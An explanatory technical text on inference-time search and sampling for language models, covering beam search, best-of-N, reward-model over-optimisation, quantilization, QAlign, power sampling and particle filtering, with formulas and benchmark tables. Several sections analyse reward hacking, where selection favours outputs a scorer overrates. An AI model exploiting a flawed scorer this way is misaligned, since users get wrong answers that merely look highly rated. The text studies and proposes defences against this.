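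Djuhera and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on three tasks. Besides Sokoban, they used FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where it has to buy a specified item. The last two give little or no reward before the end, so rough measures of progress guided the search there. On 256 test tasks per environment, the trained models succeeded at these rates:

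| Rollouts used in training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 43.7% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Best-of-N | 47.7% | 51.0% | 73.3% |
| Beam search | 52.3% | 60.7% | 85.3% |

Beam search and best-of-N each used about twice as much computation for rollouts as the independent draws. Best-of-N generated 32 rollouts for each task and kept 16. The extra computation alone explains little of the gain. On FrozenLake, doubling the number of independent draws raised success only to 49.5%, and quadrupling it raised success only to 49.8%.

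On FrozenLake's slippery ice, the same move can lead to different places, so a search that keeps the best branches also keeps the lucky ones. But the final tests used no search, so lucky branches can't have inflated the success rates directly.

These results show that beam search produced better training examples, which is weaker evidence about using it to answer a single prompt. Training also limits how wide a beam is useful. On FrozenLake, success peaked at 61.3% with width 5, then fell to 53.8% at width 20 and 45.1% at width 30, below the result for independent draws. The model learned less from very wide beams because the rollouts differed too much from what it would have done without search.

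## Why can searching harder return worse outputs?

Widening the beam lowered accuracy for several of the reasoning models above, and best-of-N can also lose accuracy as N grows. Both methods keep whatever scores highest. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate that is badly overrated.

### How luck inflates the top score

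Suppose 100 wrong answers are equally bad, and a scorer rates each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score is then about 2.5 points too high on average. Best-of-100 gained the same amount in the earlier table, but here the gain comes entirely from random error in the scores.

Dalal and colleagues apply this to beam search over reasoning steps. In their model, a pool of $n$ candidates contains one correct step and $n-1$ wrong ones. The correct step is better by a quality gap $\Delta$, and every score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Luck then raises the best wrong score by about

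$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}.$$

The correct step is a single candidate, so its score gets no such boost on average. The best wrong score overtakes it, on average, once the boost exceeds $\Delta$. Solving for $n$ gives the limit that Dalal and colleagues propose for a useful pool:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Their beam search of width $k$ tries $k$ continuations of each of its $k$ partial solutions, so the pool has $k^2$ candidates. The widest useful beam is therefore the square root of $\hat n$, rounded down.

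| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Limit on the pool | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

A slightly better scorer therefore allows a much wider search. But these candidate counts are too low, because the square-root formula overstates the boost in small pools. For the 100 wrong answers above, it gives 3.0 points instead of 2.5. With exact averages, the best wrong score overtakes the correct one at about 5, 28 and 440 candidates.

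### The same search with two scorers

Dalal and colleagues tested beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 reasoning questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and beam widths from 1 to 4. At width 1, the model writes one step at a time with no selection. They compared two ways of scoring candidates, the perplexity of the text so far (lower counted as better) and a public process reward model trained on mathematics.

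| Model | Perplexity: width 1, width 4 | Change | Process reward model: width 1, width 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3%, 71.4% | +0.1 | 71.7%, 75.1% | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7%, 54.3% | −5.4 | 59.2%, 65.4% | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4%, 38.5% | −3.9 | 42.3%, 51.2% | +8.9 |

The scorer clearly matters, since the models and the search were the same. The individual changes are less certain, because none is much more than twice its standard error, and the standard errors range from 1.0 to 3.7 points. However, those errors include differences in difficulty between subjects, so a comparison within each subject might be more precise.

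The experiment doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ for either scorer. They inferred a limit of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model from the accuracies themselves. They also couldn't look for the point where the better scorer stops helping, because a single subject at width 4 took about a week on one GPU.

### Why random noise isn't enough

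Under the formula's assumptions, selection still helps beyond the limit. With $\Delta/\sigma = 1$ and a pool of 16, six times the supposed maximum, the correct candidate gets the highest score about 26% of the time, while a random pick is correct 6% of the time. A wrong candidate usually gets the highest score because there are 15 of them, but each one is less likely to get it than the correct candidate. Whenever the noise is the same for every candidate and the gap is positive, the top-scored candidate is more likely to be correct than a random one.

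The model also includes only one correct candidate however large the pool is, but independent draws keep adding correct candidates along with wrong ones. If 40% of draws are correct, again with $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, a candidate that scores $1\sigma$ above the wrong candidates' average is correct 52% of the time, and one that scores $3\sigma$ above is correct 89% of the time. More draws push the top score up, so the top-scoring candidate is more likely to be correct as the pool grows.

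Dalal and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that a beam of width $k$ loses the correct step only if at least $k$ wrong ones outscore it, and that search may keep helping past their limit. But doing worse than one draw, as search using perplexity did with Llama and Mistral, is different from helping less than expected, because it requires high scores to go with wrong answers.

A scorer can favour wrong steps on average, which makes $\Delta$ negative. Perplexity may well do this, because highly probable text is often repetitive or ends early. Selection then makes outputs worse, even with only two candidates.

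Another possibility is that the scorer is right on average but makes larger errors on some wrong candidates. Suppose half of all draws are correct. Correct ones have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 1 then suggests that a candidate is correct, with a probability of 69%. A score of 5 almost guarantees that it is wrong, because correct candidates hardly ever score so high. Best-of-N gives these results:

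| Draws | Top-scored candidate is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 4 | 58% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 11% |

Picking the highest-scoring candidate improves the output when the pool is small but worsens it when the pool is large, even though correct candidates score higher on average than wrong ones at every pool size.

Dalal and colleagues looked for such a pattern in Mistral's answers to high-school biology questions, where search at width 4 with perplexity scored 59.7% and single draws scored 63.0%. In one case, the search dropped a path to the correct answer because a path to a wrong answer scored 0.009 higher. On 25 questions that a single draw got right and the search got wrong, the search's path consistently had the higher score, which they call reward inversion. This is weak evidence, because they chose questions the search got wrong, and a search for high scores also finds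 higher-scoring paths when it gets the answer right. The natural comparison would be the questions that only the search got right.

They also found that the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44% of selections, and they suggest checking these margins before widening a beam. Small margins are a reasonable warning sign, but they are harmless when both candidates are correct.

### Over-optimising a reward model

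The rise and fall in the last table also appears with real reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with models from the GPT-3 family in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then chose responses by the proxy's score and graded them by the gold model's score.

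For best-of-N, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the distance from the model's own distribution, which an earlier section derived. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at $d = \alpha/\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain is 0.83 at 10 draws, peaks at 1.00 around 148 draws, and drops to 0.66 at 60,000. The whole gain is lost only at about 24 million draws, because the distance grows with the logarithm of the number of draws.

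Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The peak came at almost the same distance when a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the responses instead of a 1.2-billion-parameter one.

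Random noise in the proxy may not be enough to explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, responses with higher proxy scores still have higher true scores on average, but the true score rises by less than the proxy score. For example, when the true score and the noise vary equally, a response with a proxy score 2 points above average has an expected true score 1 point above average.

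Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and strong selection would then pick answers much longer than is useful. This is their interpretation of the curve, and they didn't isolate the cause. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment, so the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

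Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons $M$ used in training. Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, normally distributed numbers with standard deviation $s$. If $K$ is the distance from the model's distribution and a response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$, the average gain is at most

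$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit comes from the number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The best possible choice is therefore the best of $2pM$ normal draws, so the square-root formula applies again. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37%. Real reward models can generalise to responses they haven't seen, which the theory allows for only through $p$.

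Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 draws on 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew about as fast as $\sqrt{\log M}$, far more slowly than $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

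The theorem limits how much anyone can gain from the data, and a policy that used the data perfectly would level off at that limit. Outputs get worse only when the proxy's scores are misleading, as in the earlier table.

### A reward model that is accurate on average

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how best-of-N can fail with a reward model that looks accurate. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary samples from the language model. Best-of-N makes no response more than $N$ times as probable as ordinary sampling does, so the average squared error on the responses it returns is at most $N\epsilon^2$, and the average error is at most $\sqrt{N\epsilon^2}$.

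Suppose a reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by a full point and scores the rest exactly. Its average squared error is only 0.0001, so it looks excellent when tested on ordinary draws. The chance of including an overrated response is 0.1% with ten draws, but 63% with 10,000.

More draws also help, because the pool is more likely to contain a good response. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal way of choosing responses. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

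$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\epsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\epsilon^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how rare the ideal choices are under the model. If the ideal method always returned a single response that the model writes 1% of the time, $C$ would be 100.

As $N$ increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. At the best $N$, the shortfall is roughly proportional to $\epsilon^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better than this in general, while the best possible method has a shortfall proportional to $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 leads to a shortfall of about 0.01 for best-of-N and about 0.001 for the best method.

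### Choosing less greedily

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, draws at random from the better-scored responses instead of always taking the top one:

1. Draw $N$ responses and score them.
2. Give a response with score $r$ the weight $\max\{0, (r - \lambda)/\beta\}$. Here $\beta$ is a setting that controls caution, and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the average weight equal to 1.
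3. Go through the responses in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

In an example from the first section, a correct response has probability 0.05 and score 0.8, and a confident wrong one has probability 0.01 and score 0.9. If everything else scores 0.3 and $\beta = 0.01$, the cutoff is 0.65, so the wrong response gets a weight of 25 and the correct one a weight of 15. Multiplying the weights by the probabilities gives a 25% chance of returning the wrong response and a 75% chance of returning the correct one.

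| Method | Chance of returning the correct response |
|---|---|
| One draw | 5% |
| Best-of-5 | 22% |
| Best-of-35, the best choice of $N$ | 59% |
| Best-of-500 | under 1% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, $\beta = 0.01$, many draws | 75% |

Further draws do no harm here, because they only make the estimate of $\lambda$ more accurate and an acceptance more likely. In general, Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed $\beta$ and enough draws, the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. With the right $\beta$, it also matches the best possible shortfall, up to a constant. But the right $\beta$ depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, and nobody knows either for a given prompt. In this example, the method returns the wrong response every time with $\beta = 0.001$.

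In experiments with the small model Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 draws, the benefit depended on the reward model. These are the changes in accuracy on GSM8K relative to ordinary draws:

| Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

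Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the stronger ones. It had a higher average than best-of-N in 8 of 12 comparisons, which included tests on MATH and MMLU, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. Huang and colleagues also picked the best $\beta$ for each case while keeping best-of-N at 8,192 draws, so some of the advantage may come from tuning. Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N does nearly as well when answers are either right or wrong.

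Another approach is to lower suspicious scores before choosing a response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty that is small for typical responses and large for unusual ones, then picks the response with the highest remaining score. This works to the extent that unusual responses are the ones the reward model overrates. On a hard problem, the correct response may be just as unusual, in which case the penalty lowers its score too.

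### Calibration and early stopping

Park, Greenewald and colleagues found in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) that even strong process reward models overestimate the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, especially on hard problems and with weak language models. To correct this, they finished partial solutions repeatedly to measure their success rates, as Snell and colleagues did, and then retrained the reward model's output layer to predict a range for that rate, including a cautious lower estimate.

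Calibrated estimates of the success rate help in setting the sampling budget. A 99% chance of at least one correct response takes 7 draws at a success rate of 0.5 and 44 at 0.1, by the earlier formula for repeated draws. If a reward model's estimate is 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1, 7 draws will include a correct response only 52% of the time. Park and colleagues used the lower estimates to set budgets, which reduced computation on mathematics problems while keeping accuracy about the same.

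Calibrating the reward model's scores may not change which response is chosen. Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores. If a correction turns every 0.9 into 0.6 and every 0.8 into 0.5, the same response wins. A correction changes the winner only if it lowers some candidates' scores more than those of other candidates with similar scores. Using a lower estimate of each score can do this when the reward model is less certain about some candidates than others.

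The same problem affects a correction that Dalal and colleagues suggest but haven't tested: subtracting the expected inflation from the top score. Subtracting it from every candidate in a pool leaves the order unchanged, and subtracting it only from the winner could promote a runner-up whose score was inflated almost as much. The corrected score would be more useful for deciding whether to trust the search's output.

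Early stopping limits the number of candidates instead. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the average true reward of best-of-N changes direction at most once as $N$ grows. Once it starts to fall after a peak, it won't rise again, so a developer can find the peak on test prompts with known answers and stop there. The reward can also fall first and then rise, in which case a developer who tests only small values of $N$ would see only the decline and might wrongly give up on best-of-N.

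Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small test set. This can reveal a useless scorer, but it doesn't show that a wide search is safe. In the earlier example with unequal errors, 2 draws beat 1, but 10 did worse. The best width also varies between prompts, so a single limit will be too high for some and too low for others.

### Quantilization

Quantilization limits selection pressure without requiring us to know where the scorer goes wrong. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. Applied to a language model, quantilization ranks responses by score and returns a random one from the top fraction $q$ of the model's distribution. In practice, for $q = 0.1$, one can draw 100 responses and pick one at random from the ten with the highest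 scores.

The guarantee concerns any harm that the score leaves out. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the model, $Q(y)$ its probability under quantilization, and $c(y) \ge 0$ the amount of such harm it causes.

1. Responses in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$ under the model. Rescaling them to a total of 1 multiplies each probability by $1/q$, and all other responses get probability 0. So $Q(y) \le \pi(y)/q$ for every response.
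2. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all responses gives

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y).$$

The expected undetected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of an ordinary draw. If 0.1% of a model's programs contain a security hole that the scorer can't detect, quantilization with $q = 0.1$ returns such a program at most 1% of the time, even if the scorer gives these programs its highest scores.

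Best-of-10 has the same worst-case factor of 10 as quantilization with $q = 0.1$, since it makes no response more than 10 times as probable as the model does. On average, its output scores higher than 91% of the model's responses, compared with 95% for quantilization. No method with this factor can do better on score than quantilization, which already gives the highest-scored responses as much probability as the cap allows.

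In the example with the confident wrong answer, setting $q = 0.06$ returns the correct response 83% of the time, because the top 6% is five parts correct response to one part wrong response. Setting $q = 0.01$ always returns the wrong one. Like $\beta$, $q$ is hard to choose without knowing how common the exploitable responses are.

The bound also depends on how often the model's ordinary outputs are flawed. If 20% of ordinary draws have a serious hidden flaw, a factor of 10 guarantees nothing. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and search over steps has a similar problem. Choosing from the top 10% at each of 20 steps can make a complete response up to $10^{20}$ times as probable. To keep the overall factor at 10, the search would have to choose from the top 89% at each step, which is almost no selection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to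 sequences of decisions in environments with finitely many states and gives a reasonably fast algorithm, but a language model has far too many possible partial responses to list.

The cap also applies to good responses. In the earlier 20-step problem, step-by-step search with a perfect checker found a solution that sampling whole responses produces about once in a million draws. Quantilizing whole responses with $q = 0.1$ would return that solution at most once in 100,000 attempts.

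## Can sampling be made to converge on high-scoring outputs?

As N grows, best-of-N keeps moving towards whichever response the scorer rates highest, even when that rating is a mistake. Several newer methods instead aim for a fixed distribution, in which high-scoring responses are more probable but the model's own probabilities still count. With more computation, their samples follow that distribution more closely rather than scoring ever higher.

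### The reward-tilted distribution

The usual choice is the reward-tilted distribution. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its score, the tilted probability is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Raising a response's score by $\beta$ multiplies its weight by $e$, or about 2.7. With a large $\beta$, the distribution stays close to the model's own. As $\beta$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest score.

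Take the earlier example with a correct response, a confident wrong one that the scorer overrates, and everything else:

| $\beta$ | Correct (score 0.8) | Confident wrong (score 0.9) | Everything else (score 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 5.0% | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 1.8% | 90.3% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 32.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.05 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Converging to this distribution does not guarantee the best response. At $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect sampler returns the wrong response about a third of the time, however much computation it uses. At $\beta = 0.05$, it is wrong more than half the time. Fixing $\beta$ stops the over-optimisation from getting worse with more computation, but it can already be severe at the chosen $\beta$.

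Reinforcement learning often targets the same tilted distribution, which maximizes the average score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. Training approximates this distribution for all prompts at once by changing the model's weights, while the methods in this section approximate it for one prompt at a time without changing them.

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, worked out roughly which $\beta$ corresponds to each N in best-of-N. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves the spread unchanged. By their formula, best-of-100 reaches about the same typical score as $\beta = 0.42\sigma$, best-of-1,000 as $0.32\sigma$ and best-of-10,000 as $0.27\sigma$. Best-of-N therefore behaves a bit like a tilted distribution whose $\beta$ falls as N grows, except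 that its scores also bunch together.

The simplest way to sample exactly from the tilted distribution is to draw whole responses from the model and accept each with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ in the example, this takes about 33 draws per accepted response. But if the tilted distribution favours a response that the model writes once in a million draws, it takes about a million draws.

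### Markov chain Monte Carlo for text

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids starting from nothing each time. It keeps one current response and repeatedly tries to rewrite part of it. The resulting sequence of responses is the chain. QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, works like this:

1. Draw a response from the model.
2. Pick a random position in it and keep everything before that position.
3. Have the model write a new ending from there.
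4. Score the new response $y'$ and accept it in place of the old one $y$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\; \exp\left(\frac{r(y') - r(y)}{\beta}\right) \frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}.$$
5. If the new response fails this test, keep the old one for another turn. Then go back to the second step.

With $\beta = 0.5$ and equal lengths, the sampler always accepts a higher-scored rewrite. It accepts one that scores 0.2 lower 67% of the time, and one that scores 1 lower 14% of the time.

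The chain settles on the right distribution because it accepts some worse responses. Suppose there are only two responses, equally long and equally probable under the model, and the second scores $\beta$ higher. The chain always accepts a move to the second response, and accepts a move back with probability $1/e$, about 0.37. In the long run it must make as many moves in each direction, so it spends $e$ (about 2.7) times as long on the second response, which matches the ratio in the tilted distribution.

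The model's probabilities don't appear in the acceptance rule because they cancel. The general rule, Metropolis–Hastings, multiplies two ratios. The first is the target probability of the new response divided by that of the old one. The second is the probability of proposing the old response from the new one, divided by that of proposing the new from the old. Because the two responses share a beginning, the first ratio contains the probability of the new ending divided by that of the old ending, and the second contains the inverse of that fraction. This leaves only the scores and the length ratio, which corrects for the random choice of position. QAlign therefore needs a model that can continue a given text, but not access to the model's probabilities.

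### QAlign against best-of-N and voting

QAlign takes a majority vote over the whole chain instead of returning the last response. For open-ended text, it uses minimum Bayes risk decoding to pick the response in the chain that is most like the others.

Faria and Smith first tested QAlign on grade-school mathematics, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward model they had trained for the task, and up to 4,096 responses per problem. On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as computation increased, while majority voting's soon levelled off. Best-of-N did better than QAlign at first, but then its error rate started to rise. The reward model is less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds redundant clauses. There, the performance of best-of-N and score-weighted voting fell more than that of majority voting, and QAlign matched majority voting only with enough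 computation.

The second test used a general-purpose reward model and a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, fine-tuned on example responses. Every method used 1,024 responses per prompt. The last column gives results for a vote over responses from a version its developers trained further on human preferences.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | Preference-trained model, majority vote |
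|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6% | 49.4% | 53.0% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| GSM8K | 74.3% | 86.3% | 85.2% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3% | 43.7% | 46.1% | 51.5% | 45.4% |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.2% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| IFEval | 59.3% | 72.6% | 49.5% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 53.5% | 62.3% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 65.6% |

For the same number of responses, QAlign generated about half as many tokens as the other methods, because it rewrites half of a response per step on average. Faria and Smith also plotted average error against arithmetic operations, and QAlign again ended with the lowest error, slightly below the preference-trained model. But QAlign must finish each rewrite before starting the next, so a chain of 1,024 responses takes far longer than sampling 1,024 responses in parallel.

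The most informative comparison is with the weighted vote, which weights each independent draw by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and would give the same answer as QAlign with unlimited draws. At 1,024 draws, it was 8 points worse than QAlign on average, probably because a few draws receive most of the weight. At $\beta = 0.5$, a response that scores 3 points higher than another counts 400 times as much, so the vote becomes close to best-of-N. The comparison with best-of-N is harder to interpret because QAlign differs from it both in how it finds responses and in voting at the end.

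Faria and Smith set $\beta$ so that the chain accepted about half of its rewrites. That keeps the chain moving, but the acceptance rate doesn't depend on whether the scores are right. A reward model that scored wrong answers well above right ones could produce the same rate.

### Sampling from a power of the model's own distribution

The scorer can also be the model itself. If the score of a response is its log-probability, the tilted distribution becomes

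$$p(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = p(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta},$$

before rescaling. This is the power distribution, usually written $p^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed it as a way to get some of the benefits of reinforcement learning without training, a reward model or a checker. They were responding to evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce.

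Lowering the temperature to $1/\alpha$ looks as if it should do the same thing, since it raises each token's probability to the power $\alpha$. But it rescales after every token, so it can't take account of what follows. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to two responses with probability 0.3 each, and B leads to one with probability 0.4. With $\alpha = 2$:

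- Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, so B gets $0.16/0.34$, or 47%.
- Squaring the token probabilities gives 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so B gets $0.16/0.52$, or 31%.

With $\alpha = 4$, the value Karan and Du used, the power distribution gives token B a probability of 61%, while low temperature gives it 16%. Low temperature favours a token if its continuations are probable in total, while the power distribution favours it if at least one continuation is very probable on its own. Karan and Du argue that the power distribution therefore helps with reasoning, where a probable early token sometimes leads only to weak continuations.

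The power distribution could also reduce accuracy. If A's two responses are the same correct solution in different words, setting $\alpha = 4$ cuts the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 39%, so a majority vote over many draws switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Low temperature would raise the chance of a correct answer to 84%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines this kind of conflict between power sampling and rules that combine several samples into one answer.

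Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with a chain much like QAlign's, but they build the response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block at low temperature, the sampler tries ten times to rewrite the existing text from a random position onward. The rewrites come from the low-temperature version of the model, so the probabilities no longer cancel in the acceptance rule, which has to include them.

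They compared this with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method, which they used for training on mathematics problems with known answers. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain draw | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
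| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, plain draw | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

With the Qwen model, power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on code, which the GRPO training hadn't included. Power sampling led by almost 60 points on HumanEval with Phi, but mostly because GRPO worked poorly on that model, barely improving its mathematics and making its programming worse than a plain draw. Low temperature alone also accounts for much of power sampling's gain over a plain draw, including 19 of the 25 points on MATH500 with the Qwen model.

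Low temperature costs nothing extra, whereas power sampling generates more text. For a response of $T$ tokens, blocks of $B$ tokens and $n$ rewrites per block, Karan and Du estimate that the sampler generates

$$\frac{nT}{4B}$$

times as many tokens as a single draw. With $n = 10$, $B = 192$ and an average response of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. The factor grows with length, because each rewrite of a longer text replaces more of it. At 30,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily write, the same settings would give a factor of about 390.

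Much of the later work tries to reduce this computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with short trial continuations, which estimate how much to adjust each possible next token's probability for the text that could follow it. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain about the next token.

### Particle filtering

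Another approach carries many partial responses forward together, as beam search does, but prunes them at random. Statisticians call this particle filtering or sequential Monte Carlo, and each partial response is a particle:

1. Start with N copies of the prompt.
2. Extend each partial response by a token or a reasoning step drawn from the model.
3. Give each one a weight, based on how much more promising the new piece makes it look.
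4. Draw N partial responses from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.
5. Repeat from the second step until the responses are complete.

Suppose four partial responses have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A beam of width 2 always drops the last two. A particle filter that draws four replacements keeps at least one copy of the lowest-weighted response with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. This helps if that response is the only correct one and was scored too low. However, the filter also loses the highest-weighted response 13% of the time, and a partial response that gets a low weight in every round will still probably disappear.

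The filter can set its weights so that mistakes in the intermediate scores cancel. Let $V_h$ be the score of a response after $h$ steps, with $V_0 = 1$ and a final score equal to $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the weight at each step is $V_h/V_{h-1}$, the product of the weights is $\exp(r/\beta)$, whatever the intermediate scores are. With enough particles, the filter therefore samples from the reward-tilted distribution. Bad intermediate scores only increase the number of particles it needs.

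Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) applied particle methods to language models in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, cite that work as evidence that sampling handles an imperfect process reward model better than score maximisation does. They also note that particle filters usually have no guarantees when computation is limited and can't go back to undo a mistake.

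A particle filter can need a very large number of particles. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses one to sample from the power distribution in a single pass. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) tested this with 64 particles and $\alpha = 4$ in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They measured the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, which is 64 when all the weights are equal and close to 1 when one particle has nearly all the weight. It fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, the 64 particles shared only 6 distinct beginnings.

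### Is the power distribution a good target?

Talwar and colleagues conclude that the practical samplers never get close to the power distribution and mainly search for probable text. They ran Karan and Du's chain for 400 steps and found that, as $\alpha$ increased, nearly all the rewrites it accepted were more probable than the current text, and the chain then stalled.

If that is right, a simple search should do about as well. They tried one that writes 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the 4 most probable and copies them. This is essentially a step-level beam search. They also tried best-of-N with the average log-probability per token as the score. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to match the power distribution directly, a method they call Power-RLOO, which removes the sampling problem. The accuracies on MATH500 were:

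| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draw | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N by average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Keeping the 4 most probable | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-RLOO | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The simple search scored within a point of Power-SMC on every model, except on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 1.5 to 3.2 points lower. With only 198 questions, those gaps could easily be due to chance. The accuracy results don't cover Karan and Du's own chain, so the only evidence against that chain is that it stalls.

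Power-RLOO failed on the base model because its responses became very short. The power distribution strengthens the same bias toward short text that led to the empty translations. Power-SMC avoided this problem because its samples did not closely follow the power distribution. On the Qwen instruct model, Power-RLOO did best on both benchmarks, so a more accurate sampler can help when the model already tends to produce responses of a suitable length. On Phi, Power-RLOO did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 but slightly better on GPQA Diamond (29.2% against 28.0%).

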